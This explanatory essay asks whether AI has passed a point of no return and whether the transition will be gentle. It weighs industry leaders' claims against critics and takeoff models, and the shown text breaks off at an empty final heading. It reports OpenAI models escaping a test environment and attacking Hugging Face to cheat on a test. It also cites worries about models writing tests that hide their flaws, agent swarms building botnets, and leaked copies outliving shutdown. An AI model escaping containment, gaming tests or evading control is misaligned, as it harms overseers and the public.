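# Has AI Progress Passed a Point of No Return, and Will the Transition Be Gentle or Jarring?

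## What has been claimed, and what a point of no return would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones. Since mid-2025, some of their leaders have said that the world is close to a threshold, or already past it, after which AI progress runs far faster and nobody can go back. Some critics accept that a threshold is near and expect the passage to be disruptive unless someone slows it. Others see no threshold, only a useful technology that will take decades to spread. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "takeoff", "singularity" and "point of no return" name different events, so a speaker can be right about one and wrong about another.

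Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". In January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI along with Tesla and SpaceX, told the Moonshots podcast that "We have entered the technological singularity" and called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", as quoted by the news agency LaPresse (2026). Musk's record calls for some caution. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers Tesla, notes that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when 2025 passed without it.

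"We're at the foothills of the singularity," Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 at the close of Google's developer conference. A few hours later, he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand and that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". This is a weaker claim than Musk's, because an era has no single moment of crossing. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that Hassabis said at an event in June that people would recognise the foothills only ten years later, looking back.

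Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has dismissed predictions that AI will end humanity, but his objections leave open whether AI progress is about to speed up in a takeoff. In a July interview, Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he called the extinction prediction "complete nonsense". Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that he also warned policymakers against "science fiction" fears. In September he was still calling such predictions irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026).

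Musk, Hassabis and Huang all sell AI or the chips that run it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, emphasizes this in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, where he treats outlandish claims as practically part of a chief executive's job. A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, but Marcus's other objection, that nobody knows what "singularity" means, is harder to dismiss.

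### What the terms mean

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its progress speeds up sharply. The mechanism people usually have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The term covers everything from a programmer using a coding assistant to a laboratory that runs without people.

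*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a small example of this loop from 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, takes a coding test, reads the logs of its attempt, makes one change to its own code and takes the test again. It archives working versions, even those that score worse than the version they came from, and can start its next change from any of them, which keeps it from getting stuck. After 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common coding test, had risen from 20% to 50%. But the program was rewriting the code around a language model, not training a better model, which is the expensive part.

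The classic argument for where such a loop could lead comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 (some citations give 1966). It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (the passage is reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

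The second step follows from the first. The third also requires each machine to find the next improvement about as quickly as its predecessor found the last one, although the easy improvements go first and new designs still have to wait for chips and experiments. Good also began with a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so his argument gives little guidance about the machines companies use now, which merely help. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

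"Singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Exponential growth never reaches one, because output that doubles every 20 years is still finite at every date. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before (8 years, then 4, then 2, and so on), infinitely many doublings fit inside 16 years, and output becomes infinite. Some models of economic history have this property. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, cites one by David Roodman in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. The model's median projection has world output reaching infinity in 2047. Output cannot be infinite, so the model presumably breaks down before that date.

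Public usage is much looser. When Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", news outlets explained the word differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) as AI that surpasses humans, and Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) as progress that accelerates beyond people's ability to predict or control it. AI could meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others.

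### Why a slow takeoff is still fast

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a numerical test of takeoff speed. As Kokotajlo describes it for the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling also comes before a two-year doubling, and so on. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of a technology is easier to build and so tends to come first, and a worse version of a very powerful AI would already have large effects on the economy.

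Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense includes four years of growth at roughly six times today's rate, possibly followed soon after by something much faster. At 3% growth a year, about the recent pace, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year takes 100%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on that scale.

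Kokotajlo also looked for times in history when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in a thousand years, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. The other case, somewhere between 10,000 and 4000 BC, seems to coincide with the start of farming, but the data are sparse. A fast takeoff would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years, including through the Industrial Revolution. This is a weak reason to expect a slow takeoff, because estimates of ancient output are rough and no earlier technology could do research.

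Gradual progress can still be alarming. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only a little lower than the one before. The post reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within a year after that.

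One weakness of Christiano's test is that it measures output, which may lag. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part that is not. The AI part can grow quickly for years while it is too small to move the total, and then the total jumps. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, makes a similar jump likely within a single job. If AI does a share *p* of the steps instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes 1/(1−*p*) times as fast, or twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion said their view depended on this point, and that they would expect a slow takeoff if AI turned out to add a great deal while people still did part of the work.

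Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, rejects the measure because in his main scenario growth stays at about 5% a year, with no boom, until everyone dies.

### Three thresholds

People use "takeoff" for three different events: AI research that accelerates itself, a break from the past trend in economic growth, and the loss of the ability to stop or reverse what is happening. These could happen years apart and in any order.

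AI research accelerates itself when AI systems do so much of the work on their successors that progress speeds up without a matching rise in human effort. The acceleration sustains itself only if the gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Axios judged in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, which it defined as AI that can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. A laboratory could cross this threshold while the wider economy changed little.

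A break in economic growth would show up in public statistics. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster whose definition Kokotajlo quotes, calls AI transformative if it makes the world economy grow ten times faster, which would mean going from 3% a year to about 30%. In principle, AI could cause such a break without improving itself, if people built systems that were capable and cheap enough for firms to use everywhere.

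"Point of no return" properly means the loss of the ability to stop or reverse a change, and it comes in two forms. In the first, removing the cause no longer restores the earlier state. For example, if a company switches off a system whose files have already leaked, the copies keep running. In the second, removing the cause would still work, but nobody can do it any more. Kokotajlo uses a version specific to AI risk, the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk, though he adds that it would probably be a long decline in influence, not a literal day.

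Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could easily come before economic growth accelerates. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but one copy might be enough to act as the power behind a political faction. AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that governments could no longer agree on a response. Kokotajlo also points to European colonial expansion. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, yet growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. A commenter objected that growth was already unusual by then, with Britain's population rising 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, and Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. The objection does not undermine his more modest conclusion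 that the abilities that speed up an economy may differ from those that take decisions away from humans. Nobody has shown that the two must appear together.

A fourth claim, that AI is smarter than people, implies none of these three. Axios quotes Musk moving directly from this claim to the Singularity in July 2026: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." But a system can outperform people at many tasks and still be poor at choosing research directions, cost more than the workers it would replace, or stop when its operator shuts it down. In September, Huang declared that AGI had arrived but continued to reject talk of extinction. The Next Web (2026) observed that AGI has no agreed definition or independent test, and that Huang supplied no definition of his own. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, investors did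 not care. The reverse implication also fails, since Kokotajlo's examples include systems weaker than people that do lasting damage when the wrong group controls them.

### The event horizon

Musk and Altman both use the same image from physics. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing, not even light, can get back out. It has no physical surface, and a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing in particular on crossing it, but no amount of thrust could then bring the ship back. The singularity lies deeper inside, where the equations give infinite values. Musk's phrase puts the point of no return at the singularity, but a traveller falling into a black hole passes the point of no return earlier, at the horizon.

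The image of an event horizon suggests that life could still feel normal after AI has passed a point of no return. This is possible, but it is also convenient for anyone who claims the point has passed, because a lack of visible change is then no evidence against the claim. Physicists can calculate the radius of a non-spinning black hole's horizon from its mass, at about three kilometres per solar mass, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI. AI's horizon, if there is one, would also depend on what people are able and willing to do, which can change.

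"Event horizon" can also mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself or the point at which people can no longer stop it. Kahn read Altman's phrase in the first sense, and offered the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that raised its own test score, as a sign that Altman might be right. That result is some evidence of a self-improvement loop but no evidence that people can no longer stop one. The researchers could inspect every change the program made in the experiment.

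The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a harder case. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the platform, apparently to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this met only some of his criteria for a singularity. The models had escaped, but they were still pursuing a task people had set, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

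### Gentle and jarring

A transition is gentle when people and institutions can adjust about as fast as their circumstances change, and jarring when they cannot. Hassabis has said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster, which would mean a hundred times as much change per year. Whether anyone could keep up also depends on how long firms need to redesign their work, how long governments need to build expertise, and how soon workers learn when to trust the systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology chief at Google, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing".

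It also matters who bears the losses. If output rises quickly while a tenth of the workforce loses its trade, the average outcome looks excellent, but the transition is still jarring for that tenth unless someone compensates them or they find comparable work.

Another question is whether people can correct mistakes. A bad law that a parliament repeals after a year does limited harm, and so does a faulty system that its operator can withdraw. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was presenting a good outcome as something to expect when the default is for things to go badly. A comfortable transition can still fail on this count. If people lost their influence gradually over many years, as Kokotajlo thinks likely, no single year need feel jarring, and by the end they might have no way to undo the loss.

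## The view that takeoff has begun and will feel manageable

On 10 June 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* on his personal blog. The essay is short and contains few numbers. It claims that takeoff has started and that living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". These claims are separate, since a real takeoff could be brutal, and people could also cope easily because no takeoff is happening. Altman has a stake in both claims. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a post on a newsletter that favours fast economic growth, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and treats the essay as serious but also meant to persuade.

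### Why takeoff would have begun already

Altman thinks the scientific insights behind GPT-4 and o3, two of OpenAI's language models, were the least likely part of the work and "will take us very far". If he is right, most of what separates today's systems from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is engineering and scale, which a company can buy. Nobody can yet confirm this, because nobody knows how many more discoveries superintelligence needs.

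His next premise is that AI speeds up AI research. Scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and Altman asks what would happen if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. He says this is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided, but calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". "Larval" implies that a fuller version will follow. The productivity reports are weak evidence for that, because they are the scientists' own estimates and because faster coding can speed up research only so much while experiments take as long as before, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

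Altman describes two more self-reinforcing loops. In the first, AI earns revenue that pays for data centres, which run stronger AI that earns more. In the second, he imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that those robots can run the mines, trucks and factories needed to make more robots, chips and data centres. He gives no doubling time, though the speed of the transition depends largely on it. If the number of robots doubled every year, a million would become about a billion in ten years. If each doubling took five years, because opening a mine or connecting a power station is slow, the same growth would take fifty years.

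Altman expects automated construction to lower the cost of intelligence towards the cost of electricity. He says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about three thousandths of a cent at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. When he wrote in June 2025, the robot loop was hypothetical, and the loops he could point to were the research tools and the revenue.

### Why it would feel manageable

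Altman argues that the transition will feel gentle partly because people quickly get used to new things. They were amazed that AI could write a good paragraph, and soon wondered when it would write a novel. Wonders "become routine, and then table stakes", the minimum anyone expects. He also thinks people are "capable of adapting to almost anything", and cites how jobs changed after the Industrial Revolution. He suggests that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs fake, though the people who hold them find them important. He expects some work to remain because people care about other people and not much about machines.

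Altman concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, but he expects the world to become richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He doubts that societies will adopt a new social contract all at once and expects many small changes that add up over decades.

Altman's last point is that an exponential curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If AI capability doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold every ten years, whatever the starting date. People at any date would therefore see a huge rise ahead and much lower capability behind them, so a forecast can sound absurd even if the years it covers feel ordinary to live through. Altman asks readers to compare how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt.

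But people have to adjust to the size of each year's change, and on an exponential curve the yearly change grows along with the total. If AI took over 1% of all jobs in one year, then 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, the curve would be smooth, and 31% of jobs would be gone after five years. Retraining schemes and courts that could absorb 2% a year would fall behind in the third year. The comparison with 2020 is weak because it covers the early part of the curve, when the yearly changes were small. Altman's best reply is that adjustment can speed up too, since AI could help people retrain or help officials draft rules. That may be true, but it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the shape of the curve.

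The singularity Altman describes is also milder than the older versions. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. *Redefining the Coming Singularity* (2017) reproduces the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about accelerating technology and a singularity beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects an unmistakable break, and notes that in the gradual version, each new AI capability may count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. If so, the claim that it has arrived is hard to test.

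Gradual change can also have a drastic result. Altman writes that "the merge happens slowly", echoing his 2017 blog post "The Merge". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes his guess in that post that humans will either be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. The article concludes that Altman's good outcome is itself human extinction. The quotations don't support so strong a conclusion, since one form of merging he listed was becoming close friends with a chatbot. Still, a slow merge would leave people very different by the end, even if each year had been comfortable.

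### How the dated predictions have fared

Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights. The most prominent test of this prediction came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased internal system had solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. The system's proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins faster and faster while its total energy stays finite, a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

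International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI first set nearly 100 AI agents to work for about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. It then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they produced a proof after 88 hours, equivalent to one agent running nonstop for about a century. They wrote some 130 billion tokens (fragments of text), so the electricity used by an average ChatGPT query is a poor guide to how much this kind of work uses. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

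Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, though "not without controversy". International Business Times reported that week that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. The institute's rules require about two years of scrutiny after publication, so the lack of acceptance means little. The Lean version leaves less room for error, because mathematicians mainly have to check whether the formal statement matches the problem.

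The other dispute was about where the proof came from. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that rumours circulated among mathematicians before the announcement and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing that Levent Alpöge of the rival company Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had settled a related problem. Their result turned out to concern a version of the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved that problem first.

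If the proof holds, Altman's prediction came true comfortably, even if a rumour about other people's work prompted the attempt. The proof is weaker evidence that takeoff has begun, because OpenAI chose the problem and decided when to add agents. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check an answer within hours, whereas a new drug needs trials and a new way of training AI needs expensive training runs.

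Altman wrote only that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". The Indian Express later reported this as a prediction that such robots would be commonplace by then, which is a much stronger claim. As of December 2026, Altman's prediction was not yet due, and it will be hard to score even after 2027. Robot arms have welded cars for decades, so in one sense these robots arrived long ago, and a year without any new ones would not contradict "may". A useful test would specify the tasks, the success rate and the cost.

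### One smooth curve, and a point of no return

Altman made his July 2026 remark about being "in the singularity" on the podcast Relentless, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. He added, "This is the moment." According to the Indian Express, he also said that AI had been following an exponential curve with no single tipping point. He called the present a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another", as it could when OpenAI started ten years earlier.

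These remarks are hard to reconcile, and the difficulty starts in the essay, which opens with "We are past the event horizon" and later describes progress as "one smooth curve". An exponential curve has no special point. If capability after *t* years is 2^*t*, then waiting another *s* years multiplies it by 2^*s*, whatever the starting date. The shape of the curve therefore gives no reason to single out June 2025 or July 2026.

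A curve that reaches infinity in finite time, like Roodman's model of world output, does have a special date. Pedersen's playful blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fits such curves to AI data and treats that date as the point where the trend either turns into something new or levels off. Marcus calls Altman's essay self-contradictory. If it is, the best candidate for the contradiction is between the essay's event horizon and its smooth curve.

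Altman could reasonably answer that a smooth curve can still cross a fixed threshold. Water behind a dam can rise at a steady rate, and the height of the dam determines when it overflows. In the same way, AI could improve steadily and at some point become able to do most AI research, or become so embedded in hospitals and banks that nobody could switch it off without serious harm. But Altman never says what the threshold is or how he knows that AI has crossed it. He can't learn either from the exponential curve alone, because the threshold depends on facts about research laboratories or hospitals.

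Altman's more recent remarks also make the shape of the curve less clear. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, he said progress had accelerated during the year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027. This could simply mean that each year's gain is bigger than the last, which is true of any exponential. If it means that the percentage growth rate is itself rising, then progress is faster than exponential and the curve no longer looks the same backwards and forwards from every date, which would weaken the reassurance Altman drew from that sameness. Even then the curve need not have a singularity, because some curves grow faster than every exponential and stay finite at every date. Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, also reports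 Altman as saying at the event that people might not be ready for what comes next, which is less reassuring than "manageable".

The other conflict is between the claim that the curve can still turn and the claim that nobody can go back across the horizon. The best reply is that one question may be settled while another is open, just as a country may be unable to bring back its king after a revolution and still be free to become a republic or a dictatorship. The July interview supports this reading, since Altman described the current fight as "AI authoritarianism or liberty", by which he meant who controls AI, not whether it gets built.

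This makes Altman's position consistent, but it no longer fits his metaphor, because every path inside a black hole's event horizon ends at the singularity. If the outcome is still open in the way that matters most, we can't infer from being "past the event horizon" whether the future will be good. This also leaves the claim of irreversibility without evidence. The research and revenue loops may speed up AI progress, but neither prevents people from halting it. Marcus replies to Altman that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and mostly don't because of greed. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a commentator, Szczerba, who allows that Altman may be right about a gentler singularity already under way but sees no evidence that machines have entered "a runaway cycle beyond human control".

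By September, Altman himself was saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). That makes sense only if the company can still choose its speed.

### Getting used to a tool and losing an occupation

Most of Altman's examples of adaptation are about users, such as someone who found ChatGPT astonishing in 2022 and ordinary in 2023 and lost nothing in between. But a translator who has grown just as used to the software may still lose her clients and have to find another income, perhaps in a trade where her experience is worth nothing. Altman knows that these cases differ. Fortune (2025) reports that about six weeks after the essay, he agreed with almost all the doubts about AI that the comedian Theo Von raised in a long interview, while still offering a hopeful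 vision.

The number of people who would be in the translator's position depends on demand. Mint reports that Altman has said AI could eventually do 30 to 40% of the tasks people now do at work. Suppose it does 35% of the work in some occupation and costs almost nothing. The same output then needs 35% fewer hours of labour, and employment holds steady only if customers buy about 54% more (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54). Altman expects something like this in software and art, because the world "wants a lot more of both". That is plausible for software, which many small firms would commission if it were cheaper, but demand for payroll processing seems very unlikely to grow that much.

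Altman's strongest reply to concerns about people who lose their work is that growing wealth could support them. Suppose again that a tenth of the workforce loses its trade, and that output doubles. If wages make up about 60% of the original output and those workers earned average pay, replacing all their income would take 6% of the old output, or 3% of the new, which a society that rich could easily afford.

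Economists, however, distinguish between a change in which the winners could compensate the losers and one in which they do. Altman promises only that people will be able to "seriously entertain" new policies, and he expects the new social contract to develop over decades, but people who lose their jobs will need income much sooner. Much of the new wealth may also appear outside the countries that lose jobs, where their governments can't tax it. Even workers who are compensated would lose some of what they get from an occupation, because money does not replace all of it.

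### What Altman makes gentleness depend on

Near the end of the essay, Altman proposes that people first solve the alignment problem, by which he means being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He does not claim that anyone has solved alignment, nor does he estimate how long it will take. The prediction in the title is therefore conditional on these steps, which makes it closer to Zvi's complaint about the default outcome than it first appears.

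Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which gives people what they want in the next minute at the expense of what they want in the long run. In the July interview, as the Indian Express recounts, he described making himself use TikTok for research while OpenAI was building a video app. He limited himself to ten minutes before bed, but soon spent three hours on it one Saturday afternoon. The story counts against his argument about routine, because people got used to feeds very quickly and the habit itself was harmful.

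The order of the two steps matters because wide access is hard to take back. Altman notes that a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of users can do a great deal of damage. He argues for spreading AI anyway because society is resilient and learns from its mistakes. That argument applies to mistakes people can see and undo. A company that releases a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. If it instead keeps the model on its own servers, it can withdraw access but holds the concentrated control that Altman wants to avoid.

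He has since put more weight on access. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he warned that concentrating AI in one company or country could lead to a global crisis, and proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Евроком's *Сам Алтман* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. By July he was calling the safety and economic issues "very real" but not the central fight, and arguing that every time humanity has traded liberty for safety, the result has been "a long-term net loss". Two months later he was saying that safety must set the pace. These positions are compatible if alignment is nearly solved, or if wide access helps to solve it by exposing faults early. If neither is true, spreading the technology first removes the chance to correct it, and his own plan for a gentle transition depends on that chance.

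## The view that takeoff is beginning and will be disruptive unless slowed

Some people accept Altman's claim that takeoff is beginning but reject his forecast that it will be gentle. They expect AI to improve faster than anyone can find and correct its faults, and they want companies or governments to slow it down. Zvi made several of the main arguments in his June 2025 reply to Altman.

Altman had remarked that the world was much less weird than one might expect so close to superintelligence. Zvi answered that being close to building something doesn't make the world weird, and called this the "calm before the storm". He also doubted that people had got used to AI. Even he had not found time to work out everything the newest models could do, and he thought most people took a few easy gains and ignored the rest. He saw this slow uptake as the main reason AI had not yet caused more fraud and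 disinformation. If he was right, people still had to adjust to what AI could already do, as well as to whatever came next.

Zvi's main objection is that human adaptability has limits. People can't adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they live on, and adapting won't let them beat a far more capable rival. He thinks the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent because workers who lost their jobs to machines could move into work that machines couldn't do. If AI does the new jobs better too, the only jobs left will be those where customers insist on a human. He gives the example of chess. After computers overtook the best players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for a while, but eventually the human partner stopped adding anything.

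An economist might reply that, because of comparative advantage, people could still find work even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power is limited and has better uses. But their wages might not cover rent and food.

Zvi also complains that Altman's plan for safety is simply to "solve alignment", with no method for doing so. An AI that acts on what humanity collectively wants will sometimes have to refuse what its user wants, and Altman leaves society to decide which comes first. Zvi grants that Altman has one good reason to wait, since a much richer society could settle painful trade-offs later, perhaps with AI's help, while anyone who proposes them now will only attract attacks. But waiting works only if people still control the future by then.

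### A century of change in ten years

Philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of the research group Forethought, quantify the worry about speed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In its summary of the paper, Forethought asks readers to imagine all the science and technology they would expect by 2125 arriving within a single decade, and says the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out".

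Forethought estimates that the total amount of thinking AI systems do is growing more than twentyfold a year. Once AI can replace human researchers, even much slower growth would add enormously to the world's research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect very rapid technological progress even if AI never speeds up its own development, companies soon stop adding computing power, and gains in algorithmic efficiency slow down. Their argument is stronger than Good's in one respect, because it depends only on AI being able to replace human researchers and not on a self-improvement loop. It applies best in fields where progress is limited mainly by the amount of thinking available. In drug trials, for example, a million extra researchers could improve the design, but they would still need five years to observe five years of side effects.

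A century of technological change in a decade would cause trouble wherever people and institutions, including parliaments and courts, still worked at human speed. If everything sped up tenfold, the decade would be no harder to handle than an ordinary century. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, after living through the Cuban missile crisis and learning from it. If technology moved ten times faster, those 23 years of technical change would take about 28 months. A law that takes five years to draft, pass and enforce would arrive after fifty years' worth of change.

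The hard decisions would also overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse call them "grand challenges", and their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and whether some digital beings deserve moral consideration. Many of these decisions would be hard to reverse, so a government that got one wrong while busy with another might be unable to correct the mistake.

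AI research might speed up even if the whole economy doesn't. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that recursive self-improvement may make AI more capable faster than safety research can advance, the company developing it can deliberate, or society can understand and respond. A laboratory's managers could therefore fall behind well before the public notices anything.

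### Two warnings from Anthropic

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar case in *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that AI was doing a growing share of the company's development work, and that with enough computing power the trend pointed to a system that could design its successor. They added, "We are not there yet," and did not consider such a system inevitable.

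They give two answers to the objection that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this choice matters most. The first is that great ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is now good at that kind of work. The second is that even if AI never learns to choose problems well, each researcher can now direct far more work than before, so progress still speeds up.

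The second answer supports only a limited acceleration. If setting direction makes up 5% of the work and stays at human speed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to twentyfold. Favaro and Clark acknowledge the problem and report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

They sketch three futures. In the first, which they think unlikely, the trend stalls. In the second, where they believe we are heading, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, computing power determines the pace and people mostly supervise. They worry that in this case the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could grow worse as each model builds the next. A flawed model might pass its flaw to its successor and write tests that fail to catch it.

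Favaro and Clark also concede, sounding a little like Altman, that even full self-improvement would not change factories or markets overnight or bring elections forward. For most people, slow processes outside the laboratory would still set the pace of change. Favaro and Clark do not find this reassuring, because they can't predict what happens when very fast AI development collides with human institutions.

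Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the *option* to slow or pause AI development, and said Anthropic would expect to use it if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported a stronger request, that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. Verification is the difficult part, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

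By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the slowing to begin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: the attack on Hugging Face, and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that timeframe.

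He also thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do go wrong in ways researchers can learn from, so time to study them is more useful now. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability.

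Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because the law makes some of this coordination difficult.
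3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep restrictions on advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States.

An extra year or two would help safety researchers more than legislators. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September he admitted that laws take time and asked companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. But each company has a commercial reason to let others slow down while it keeps going.

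### What more than twenty researchers agreed on

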